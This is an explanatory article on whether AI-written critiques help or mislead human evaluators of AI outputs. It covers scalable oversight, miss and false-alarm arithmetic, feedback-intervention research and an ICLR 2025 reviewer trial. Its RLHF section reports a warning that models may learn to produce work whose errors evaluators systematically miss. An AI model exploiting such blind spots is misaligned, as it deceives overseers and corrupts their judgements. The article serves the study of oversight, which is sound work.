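# When AI-Generated Critiques Help or Harm Human Evaluators of AI Outputs

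## How AI critiques are used in human evaluation and how their effect is measured

Companies that build AI models rely on people, called evaluators, to judge whether a model's answer, summary or code is sound, or which of two versions is better. Researchers have tried to help evaluators with a second AI model, called the critic, which reads the same output and writes a critique pointing out a supposed flaw. A good critique draws attention to an error the evaluator would have missed, but a bad one can lead the evaluator to reject an answer that was fine.

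### Where human judgement enters, and where it fails

Human judgement has its most direct effect in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes that the method works because judging an answer usually takes less time than writing an ideal one. But evaluators' mistakes also affect the scores. If evaluators regularly overlook one kind of error, training may reward answers that contain it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may in this way learn to produce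 work that looks good but has errors people systematically fail to notice.

People also judge outputs when developers test a system. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), annotators checked whether the errors flagged by AI judges were real. People also monitor systems already in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says humans cannot approve each action of an agent that executes long chains of them, and lists AI-assisted oversight among the alternatives. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's own code and comments on some of them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

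Unaided human judgement is not very good on hard tasks. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about fifty minutes per item, but still missed many of the bugs that other contractors had planted. Experts do better, but not reliably. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The company believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. Scientific American reported that experts were soon questioning several submissions to the same challenge that had at first looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days.

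Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled view on the value questions they answer. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A critic can do little about this kind of failure, and where no stable verdict exists, it is hard to say what a more accurate one would be. Claims about how critiques affect accuracy therefore make most sense for tasks with a checkable answer, such as deciding whether a program has a bug or a sentence is true.

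### Scalable oversight and the critic's place in it

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that help people judge AI outputs that are too difficult or too numerous to judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on difficulty, defining the problem as how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In a talk about the OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz focused on volume, saying that people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Because "scalable" covers both problems, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of difficulty in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper.

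Several methods use AI to help people evaluate AI outputs. In debate, an AI argues both sides of a question before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate and then use it to evaluate harder ones. A critic is about the simplest kind of assistant, and it can form part of these larger schemes. The case for using one assumes that evaluating the help is easier than evaluating the original answer, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their example is that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. The assumption is plausible for many bugs but less obviously true of, say, a complaint that a long argument neglects some consideration. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related point that people must still make judgement calls after a hard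 judgement is split into easier parts, although those calls may be easier.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, whereas Trębacz presents the code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Both can be right only if a critic that comments on code does not count as a "protocol".

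### One assisted judgement, step by step

McAleese and colleagues give a small example of a question, an answer and a critique. The question asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path starts with the name of the safe directory. According to the critique, this check is insecure because a user could get around it with symbolic links (files that point to other files) or by giving another directory a similar name. The critique also recommends a different check.

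The evaluator then has to check the critique, and trying a case is the quickest way. The path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" starts with "/safedir" but lies outside that directory, so a check that compares only the opening characters would let it through. The critique is correct and the flaw matters, so the evaluator judges the answer to be flawed.

Saunders and colleagues divide this chain into tasks. The first is to write an answer A to a question Q, the second is to use Q and A to write a critique C, and the third is to use Q, A and C to judge, yes or no, whether the critique is valid and helpful. Whether the answer has any flaw at all is a separate yes-or-no judgment, so an evaluator may reject a critique and still reject the answer for a reason the critique didn't mention.

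A critique can mislead an evaluator by describing a flaw that the answer does not have (a hallucinated flaw) or one that is real but trivial (a nitpick). Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect and used a separate score to decide whether a critique was needed, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a flaw. A review that finds no flaws can also mislead. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk of their reviewer, because teams could start to treat such a review as a guarantee of safety.

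In this example the critique is about the function, not the evaluator's skill. Psychologists use the term "feedback intervention" for information that someone else gives a person about that person's own task performance, such as a message that the evaluator has just approved an insecure function and has missed four of the last ten bugs. Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), found that feedback can lower performance as well as raise it, but it covered only this kind of information, so its figures cannot be used to estimate the effect of critiques. The same words can be both a critique of an answer and feedback on the evaluator's performance. "This path test is insecure" is a comment on the answer if the evaluator reads it before deciding, but it is also a correction if the evaluator has already approved the function.

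### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

A study needs a reference verdict, or ground truth, to score a judgement. Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that has more knowledge than they do but less than experts, and the experts assess the result only at the end. A prepared answer key can replace the experts. Researchers can also plant the flaws themselves, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs in code.

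An evaluator can then err by failing to report a real flaw (a miss) or by marking a sound answer as flawed (a false alarm). This distinction comes from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues, which an overseer may fail to notice because of a poor interface, too little time or lapses of attention.

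Let q be the share of answers that are flawed, h the share of flawed answers that the evaluator catches, and f the share of sound answers that the evaluator wrongly marks as flawed. Correct verdicts come from flawed answers caught and sound answers passed, so

accuracy = q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

Suppose critiques raise h from 0.50 to 0.75 and f from 0.10 to 0.20 (these numbers are invented). The evaluator then catches 50% more flaws. The results for 1,000 answers are as follows.

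| Flawed answers | Condition | Flaws caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | Unaided | 100 | 80 | 82% |
| 200 (20%) | With critiques | 150 | 160 | 79% |
| 500 (50%) | Unaided | 250 | 50 | 70% |
| 500 (50%) | With critiques | 375 | 100 | 77.5% |

The same critiques lower accuracy by 3 points in one set of answers and raise it by 7.5 points in the other. They help when the gain on flawed answers, q × 0.25, exceeds the loss on sound ones, (1 − q) × 0.10. The gain and loss are equal at q = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or about 29%. This calculation assumes that h and f stay the same as q changes, which may not hold for real evaluators, since someone who has just seen ten flawed answers in a row may well be more suspicious of the eleventh.

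When flaws are rare, a verdict of "flawed" is also less likely to be correct. With 20% of answers flawed, the unaided evaluator in the example rejects 180 answers, of which 100 (56%) are flawed. With critiques, the evaluator rejects 310, of which 150 (48%) are flawed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case from medicine, a breast cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of the women the test flags have it.

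Plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and often they are not. In the example with 20% flawed answers, critiques bring 50 more catches and 80 more false alarms, so they are still worth having if a miss costs more than 1.6 times as much as a false alarm (leaving aside the time spent reading them). Trębacz and colleagues apply a similar calculation to each comment their reviewer might make:

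P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

They chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. For automated checks during training, they do the opposite and accept more false alarms, since no developer has to read the results.

An increase in the flaws evaluators find with a critic's help, such as the 50% increase in OpenAI's first critique experiment, therefore measures only h. It does not by itself show better judgement, because an evaluator who rejected everything would catch every flaw but be right only as often as answers were flawed. The choice of test items can hide this problem completely. If every item contains a known flaw, q is 1, the second half of the formula is zero, and a study of verdicts has no sound answers on which to record a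 false alarm. *Counsel*, by contrast, left errors uncounted because its annotators reviewed only the agent runs in which an AI judge had flagged something, though this saved a great deal of labour.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the comparisons a study needs

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how people used the help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical papers, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For critiques, it is more useful to define over-reliance slightly more strictly, as doing worse than one would have unaided because one followed incorrect AI help. Otherwise, researchers would blame the critic for mistakes the evaluator would have made anyway. Under-reliance is judging wrongly even though the help was correct.

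How often people agree with an AI doesn't measure how well they tell its correct answers from its errors. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts everything it proposes will be 90% accurate without catching any of its errors.

Many studies ask participants for a judgement, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. Von Felten and colleagues count switching from a right judgement to follow wrong advice as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong judgement despite right advice as under-reliance. When the first judgement and the advice agree, they note, the design can't show whether the person relied on the AI or just thought the same. A drawback of the design is that deciding first can itself make people less ready to follow the AI, and it removes most of the chance for anchoring, where seeing a verdict first pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Jain and colleagues instead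 compared separate groups, with and without help, on the same items.

Any study needs a comparison with unaided humans to show whether the critiques changed anything. It should also report how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did clearly better than people alone (a standardised difference of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone (−0.23). In one set of experiments they discuss, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The bird result is an example of complementarity, where human and AI together judge more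 accurately than either does alone. When the combination does worse than the AI alone, the human's part is not improving the verdicts, though there may be legal or safety reasons to keep a human involved.

Last, a study should report its results separately for items where the AI help was right and items where it was wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some work reports only whether human and AI together beat the human alone. In another invented case, unaided evaluators score 70% on items where the critic is right and 65% on items where it is wrong. With critiques, they score 85% and 40%. If the critic is right on 80% of items, critiques raise overall accuracy from 69% to 76%, and the study looks like a success. If the same evaluators get harder items, on which the critic is right only half the time, and those four rates hold, critiques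 lower accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%.

Judging whether a critique was "right" takes some care, because the same critique can correctly describe a serious bug and also make a false claim. Jain and colleagues sorted items by the assistant's final verdict, but they note that even where the verdict was wrong, the evidence the assistant had gathered may have been sound and useful to the evaluator.

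## The 1996 meta-analysis: why some feedback lowers performance

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists expected people to perform better when told how well they were doing at a task. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1913), positive feedback acts as a reward that strengthens correct behaviour and negative feedback as a punishment that weakens incorrect behaviour, so both should improve performance. A widely cited 1956 review by Ammons concluded that knowing one's results increases learning and motivation.

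In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi describe how weak some of this support was. Ammons cited work on a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right, but ignored its inventor's report that the device had made some learning worse, including that of Russian vocabulary. Ammons also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their work.

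### The average effect

For *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi went through about 3,000 papers and technical reports and kept 131. A study had to compare people who received feedback with people who received none, measure how well they performed, have at least ten participants and report enough detail to calculate an effect. Kluger and DeNisi dropped studies that combined feedback with some other treatment, since nobody could tell which had caused the effect. The remaining studies yielded 607 effect sizes, based on 23,663 observations.

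Each effect size is a value of Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean score with feedback − mean score without feedback) / standard deviation of scores.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Dividing the difference between the groups with and without feedback by it puts typing speeds and exam marks on one scale. The mean of the 607 effects was d = 0.41. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of 4.1 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback does better than about 66% of people without it.

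That is a respectable gain for something as easy as telling people how they did. But more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning the group with feedback did worse than the group without it.

### How far the effects spread

The mean and the share below zero are enough for a rough estimate of the spread, if one assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution. In such a distribution, a third of the values lie more than 0.43 standard deviations below the mean. Here zero lies 0.41 below the mean, so

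0.43 × σ = 0.41, which gives σ ≈ 0.95.

The standard deviation of the effects is then more than twice their mean. A quarter of the effects would be below about −0.23 and another quarter above about 1.05. With a spread this wide, the average is a poor predictor of what any particular kind of feedback will do.

Small experiments give noisy results, so some spread in the measured effects is inevitable. The 1996 data had about 39 observations per effect (23,663 / 607). If those observations are split into two equal groups, chance alone gives d a standard deviation of about 2/√39, or 0.32. If feedback had the same effect of 0.41 everywhere, roughly 10% of the measured effects would be negative by chance. The share would be somewhat higher in practice, because some studies were smaller than average, but it would be unlikely to reach a third. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error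 could not explain the negative effects, which means that feedback did lower performance in some situations.

Later writers often misquote the figure. *Teacher Feedback Practices, Student Feedback Motivation, and Feedback Behavior*, for example, gives it as one third of the studies, but it is a share of the effects. The 131 studies contributed more than four effects each on average, and a single study could contribute both positive and negative ones. The figure also doesn't mean that feedback harmed a third of the people who received it. Each d compares group averages, so some people may have got worse in a group that improved overall, and vice versa.

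### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the spread. It builds on control theory, an account of behaviour in which people compare the current situation with a goal or standard and act to close the gap.

Suppose a trainee translator aims for at most two errors a page and learns that the last page had six. The gap between target and result gives the trainee a reason to change something, but attention is limited, and the trainee acts only on the gaps that get attention. Feedback changes behaviour by moving attention, and where it moves depends on the form of the feedback. A list of the mistranslated verbs directs the trainee to the details of the task. A bare count of six errors may instead make the trainee wonder whether to try harder. If the supervisor adds that most beginners make fewer errors, the trainee may start to worry about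 being a bad translator.

The theory arranges these objects of attention in a hierarchy, with learning the task at the bottom, motivation for the task in the middle, and "meta-task" processes, including thoughts about the self, at the top. Its main prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention up the hierarchy towards the self.

Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why attention to the self can hurt performance. It uses up mental resources that the task needs, and it sets off emotional reactions that can interfere with the work. Someone worried about looking incompetent may also put effort into protecting their self-image. A simple task leaves resources to spare, so attention to the self may even help. Kluger and DeNisi compare this with social facilitation, the finding that people do easy tasks better, and hard tasks worse, when others are present. In a small experiment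 by Kairi (1996), participants had to touch whichever of three lights was farthest from the other two. With an experimenter sitting beside them, they moved their hands faster once they had decided but took slightly longer to decide, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The same intervention may therefore help one part of a task while hindering another.

Praise, like harsh criticism, can draw attention to the self, so the theory differs from the common-sense view that only criticism is risky.

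### What the moderator analyses found

A moderator is a feature that changes the size of an effect. Kluger and DeNisi grouped their effects by features of the feedback, task and setting, and compared the averages. The table gives the mean d for effects with and without each feature, with the number of effects in brackets. For threat to self-esteem and task complexity, it compares roughly the highest and lowest quarters. Each row covers only some of the 607 effects, so its two averages may not centre on the overall mean of 0.41.

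| Feature | Present or high | Absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| A computer delivers the feedback | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| People also have a set goal | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Feedback is discouraging | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
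| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Task complexity | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |

Most of these results fit the theory. Feedback that gave the correct solution, which keeps attention on the details of the task, had larger effects. Praise and discouragement both draw attention to the person and had smaller effects, although only discouraging feedback had a negative average. A computer is less likely than a supervisor to make people think about how they look to others, which may explain its advantage. A goal set beforehand gives people a standard for the task, so they have less reason to look for one by comparing themselves with colleagues.

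On average, feedback had almost no effect on the most complex tasks. Kluger and DeNisi call it ironic that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from the typical kind.

Other results gave the theory less support. News of failure and news of success had similar effects on average, though one might expect them to differ. Kluger and DeNisi later suggested that people respond through two systems. In one, good results bring pleasure and distracting thoughts unrelated to the task. The other responds to the size of the gap in either direction, with more arousal and more thought about the task. The two could cancel out in the average, but this explanation came after the result and still needed its own tests. The theory also could not be used to predict which kinds of task respond well to feedback. Kluger and DeNisi acknowledged that they did not know what makes feedback on playing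 tennis work differently from feedback on managing employees.

Studies were not randomly assigned to use praise or computers, so the table's comparisons may also reflect other differences between studies. For example, if researchers who used computers also tended to choose simpler tasks, the simpler tasks would explain part of the computer's apparent advantage. Kluger and DeNisi also tested the theory on the same effects whose variation had prompted it. The table is reasonable evidence that the features matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because they shift attention.

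### Later meta-analyses

The largest follow-up, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), covers education. It pooled 994 effects from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found a mean of d = 0.55. Of these effects, 17% were negative, about half the share in the 1996 analysis. The two results aren't fully independent, because the newer analysis includes the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's data.

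Several findings suggest that 0.55 is too high. Some effects taken from earlier meta-analyses were implausibly large. One, from a study that used music as a reward, was 11.98, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how the earlier analyst had arrived at it. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the mean to 0.48. Among the remaining effects, studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared the same students before and after feedback averaged 0.63. Students may improve between two tests for reasons other than feedback, so 0.42 is the better guide, and it is almost the same as the 1996 mean. Published journal articles also showed larger effects (0.49) than dissertations (0.36), and only the journal articles had the lopsided pattern of results that suggests publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish studies in which feedback failed or did harm, the true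 share of negative effects is higher than 17%.

The effect of feedback depended heavily on its content. Rewards and punishments, which carry little information, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which marks an answer right or wrong and gives the right one, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped students manage their own learning averaged 0.99, though this figure rests on only 42 effects. For motivation rather than learning, Wisniewski and colleagues found that 21% of effects were negative, and that 86% of the interventions behind these negative effects were uninformative rewards or punishments. These results agree with the 1996 finding that correct solutions help and praise does little. A simpler explanation than attention is that people can't correct a mistake until they know what it is.

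Feedback from software does about as well as feedback in general. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found a mean effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions in digital learning. It also found that even telling learners only whether an answer was right was better than giving no feedback. *Automated feedback and writing* reports a mean effect of 0.55 from 20 studies of programs that comment on students' texts. The figure would have been 0.77 without a correction for how well the students wrote beforehand. In all these studies, the software commented on the learner's own work.

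Research on doctors and other health professionals is closer to evaluation, because the recipients are experienced and the decisions are real. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how a clinician practises and tells the clinician the result. A 2025 review by the health-research organisation Cochrane found that the effects varied widely but were mostly small to moderate improvements. EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), an article from an Australian primary-care network, gives the review's average effect as 6.2 percentage points across 292 randomised trials.

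The Cochrane review concluded that feedback may be most effective when recipients can see how they compare with high-performing peers. This is hard to reconcile with feedback intervention theory, which predicts that comparing people with their peers will draw attention to the self. *Building theories of knowledge translation interventions* argued on these grounds that showing clinicians how they compare with others can be "precisely the wrong thing to do", because those who did badly might dismiss the data to protect their self-image and those who did well might see no reason to improve. A comparison with high performers may work partly as a goal, which the theory predicts will help. But if the theory can account for either result, it gives little guidance on whether to show the comparison.

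Evidence on how feedback should be delivered, and by whom, is also mixed. In the 1996 data, spoken feedback had smaller effects than other kinds. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* reports that in an earlier Cochrane analysis, feedback worked better when clinicians received it both verbally and in writing than in one form alone, and when it came from a supervisor or senior colleague rather than an unknown investigator. Feedback from regulators was less effective, possibly because it caused distress that distracted clinicians from the task. The result for regulators fits the theory, but the result for supervisors is harder to explain, since a supervisor's opinion might make people think about themselves.

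### Objections to pooling such different studies

Critics of meta-analysis often complain that it combines studies too different to compare, and research on feedback is an obvious target. Wisniewski and colleagues pooled studies of feedback on tasks from handstands to foreign languages, given to people from kindergarten children to university professors. Their I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 83%, and splitting the studies by any one moderator hardly reduced it. They defend pooling as a first step towards finding out what makes feedback work, but warn against relying on the average. The objection weakens Kluger and DeNisi's argument less than it weakens the claim that feedback "has an effect of 0.41", because their main finding was the variation in effects itself.

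The share of negative effects is a poor estimate of the probability that feedback will lower performance in a given case. The figure of more than a third depends on which experiments researchers happened to run up to the mid-1990s. If they had run fewer experiments with discouraging feedback, the share would have been smaller, even though feedback itself would have worked the same way. A manager who introduces feedback in a particular office therefore does not face a one-in-three chance of making things worse.

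Others doubt the quality of the studies. *Teachers' use of research evidence in practice* (See, Gorard and Siddiqui) describes the evidence that feedback improves learning as unclear, because many studies are small and have mixed results. Pooling studies reduces random error but doesn't correct for flaws in their design.

Researchers still use feedback intervention theory, though often as background rather than as a theory to test. Zyberaj (2026), in *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, uses it to interpret a meta-analysis of 24 studies of supervisors' feedback. The meta-analysis covers how employees perceive feedback, whether they accept it, and whether they want and intend to act on it, but not whether they then perform better.

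### What the theory would predict for AI critiques

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a piece of code is sound, and a critic's comment points to a line and explains why it fails. If the comment worked like feedback, the 1996 results would give some grounds for optimism, because the comment concerns details of the task, comes from a computer and contains no praise. If it also shows how to fix the line, it resembles feedback that includes the correct solution. A clear written standard for what counts as a flaw could keep the evaluator's attention on the code, as a goal does in the feedback studies.

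However, developers want critics most for answers that people find hard to judge, and feedback on the most complex tasks had an average effect of 0.03. The theory would also predict lower performance if the interface made evaluators think about themselves. A message such as "the AI found three bugs that you missed" might do this even if a neutral comment had the same technical content. On a difficult item, the evaluator would then have less attention left for checking whether the three bugs exist.

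But these predictions rest on an analogy that fails at the theory's first step, because the critique describes a gap in someone else's answer. The evaluator usually has no duty to close that gap and can do the job perfectly by reporting that the answer is bad. A harsh critique of a chatbot's code need not threaten the evaluator's self-esteem, so the finding that discouraging feedback lowers performance gives no reason to expect harm from one.

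Feedback studies measure whether people do the task better after learning how they did, while studies of critiques usually measure whether the evaluator reaches the right verdict on the answer being critiqued. A critique can therefore succeed by supplying one missing fact, even if the evaluator learns nothing that would help with the next answer.

In feedback intervention theory, even accurate feedback can lower performance by distracting or upsetting people. The theory was not designed to explain another way critiques can do harm, which is that a calm and attentive evaluator may believe a hallucinated flaw and become less accurate as a result. In Zyberaj's meta-analysis, 12 of the 24 studies examined the credibility of the supervisor or the feedback, and credibility was among the characteristics most closely associated with how employees responded. Greater acceptance is welcome when a manager's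 advice is sound, but with a critic that is sometimes wrong, it helps only if evaluators accept the correct critiques more readily than the false ones.

The analogy is stronger when a critique contradicts a verdict the evaluator has already given, or when an AI checks the evaluator's ratings for mistakes. The evaluator may then defend the earlier judgement instead of reconsidering it, and the wording of the comment could matter as much as its accuracy.

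No known study has tested feedback intervention theory on evaluators who read AI critiques. Researchers could test it directly and fairly simply by giving two groups critiques with the same technical content, on both easy and hard items, but presenting them to one group as comments on the answer and to the other as corrections of the evaluator's judgement. If critiques cause harm by drawing attention to the self, the second group should do worse, mainly on hard items, even when the critique is correct. If evaluators are harmed only by believing false claims, performance should fall on items where the critique is wrong, however it is presented.

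## When the AI gives feedback on the evaluator's own work

A scientist who reviews a paper for a conference is an evaluator who gives their judgement in a written review. An AI that comments on that review gives the scientist feedback in Kluger and DeNisi's sense, so their theory applies directly here.

### Comments on peer reviews at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and reported it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The conference received 11,603 papers and assigned each to about four reviewers. The researchers split the papers into three equal groups, in which an AI system would comment on none, half or all of the reviews. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

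An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system read the review and the paper (but not the reviewer's scores) and looked for three kinds of problem. If a criticism was vague, it asked the reviewer to be more specific. If the paper already answered a question, it pointed to the passage. If a remark was unprofessional, it suggested rewording. It did not suggest new criticisms of the paper. Two copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth corrected errors and removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked comments that only praised the reviewer or repeated the review. 18,946 reviews received comments, usually three or four each. Most of the other reviews in the feedback group needed none.

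These comments had several features associated with larger effects in the 1996 data, and they were also private. In *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024), the same team promised that only the reviewer and the programme chairs would see them.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, against 9.4% in the control group. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the system rated as already good enough, whose writers had less reason to revise. Even if none of those writers revised, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4% (5,031 of 22,467), so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 points. Reviewers who revised incorporated about two thirds of the comments they received.

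| Outcome | With feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 21 words | 7 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them | 116 words | 110 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during this discussion | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

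Neither acceptance nor the average change in scores differed significantly between the groups. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise and had tended to submit early. In the randomised comparison, the gain was only 14 words.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews only from those whose writers had taken up more than 60% of the comments. The conference's summary, Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, omits this restriction and says that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases. Length may also explain part of the preference, since Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a peer review's length strongly biased people's ratings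 of it.

None of these results shows that reviewers judged the papers more accurately, because the trial had no ground truth, such as planted errors or an expert panel's verdict. Feedback can make a mistaken objection longer, more specific and easier for the authors to answer without correcting the mistake.

The comments on misunderstandings came closest to addressing the accuracy of reviews, because each pointed to evidence that the reviewer might be wrong. The system rarely made them because its instructions required it to be certain and to provide an exact quotation. In one example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The comment corrected an oversight, but the trial does not show whether the new request was reasonable.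 Reviewers who revised their reviews were also more likely than other recipients to raise their confidence scores, but nobody knows whether the increase was justified.

### Writing for an AI judge

An AI can also change people's work before it gives any feedback, if they know it will grade them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told a random half that a human would grade the captions and the other half that ChatGPT would. The captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each caption ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a dollar.

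The participants described pictures and did not evaluate answers. The treatment was also telling them who or what the judge was, not how well they were doing, so it isn't a feedback intervention in the usual sense. But the experiment is relevant to evaluators who write reports that an AI will grade.

People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote an average of 251 characters, compared with 229 in the other group, a difference of 0.278 standard deviations. They also spent less time on each caption (85 seconds compared with 94) and pasted text into 20.1% of captions rather than 10.4%, which suggests that they used outside tools more.

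Whether their captions were worse depends on the grader. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions on a scale from 0 to 9. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT (6.05 against 6.32), but the students gave them slightly higher ones (5.07 against 4.97). The two agree only after an adjustment for length. The students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters were worth about 0.22 points. Subtracting this from the raw difference gives

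0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12.

Among captions of equal length, the students also graded those written for ChatGPT lower. With further controls, Almog and colleagues estimated the drop at 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who or what did the grading.

This adjustment has a weakness, because the treatment affected how long the captions were. People who write 250 characters for a human may be more diligent than people who write 250 for ChatGPT, so comparing captions of equal length may mean comparing different kinds of people. The finding that people wrote more for the AI comes directly from the randomised comparison, and is more secure than the finding that they wrote worse.

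The participants did take the judge into account, since the groups differed only in who the judge was. But they may have been thinking about what the judge would reward rather than about themselves. If the judge did draw attention to the self, a human should do so more than ChatGPT, and on a difficult task this should make work for the human worse. Instead, work for the human received higher adjusted grades. This does not refute the theory, because captioning may be easy enough for an audience to help, as research on social facilitation would predict.

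One simpler explanation, which Almog and colleagues suggest, is that participants assumed a human would prefer short, polished captions. If so, they were wrong, because the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. People may also care more about a human's approval. When asked how happy a high score from their judge made them, participants averaged 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. This difference is small and self-reported, and it does not show that those feelings affected the captions.

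The use of outside tools explains at most part of the results. Captions written for ChatGPT were longer even among those without pasted text, and the students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. A belief that ChatGPT grades more leniently can't explain the results, because participants competed for bonuses only against others with the same judge.

### Learning from outcomes

With outcome feedback, people learn after each decision whether they were right. The feedback usually comes from an answer key rather than an AI, but it concerns their own performance and may help them learn when to trust an AI's advice.

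The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that people need to learn this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23), but the results differed greatly depending on which was better. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), while where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

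The problem persists with more capable AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure is based on the 171 of 1,955 effects for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

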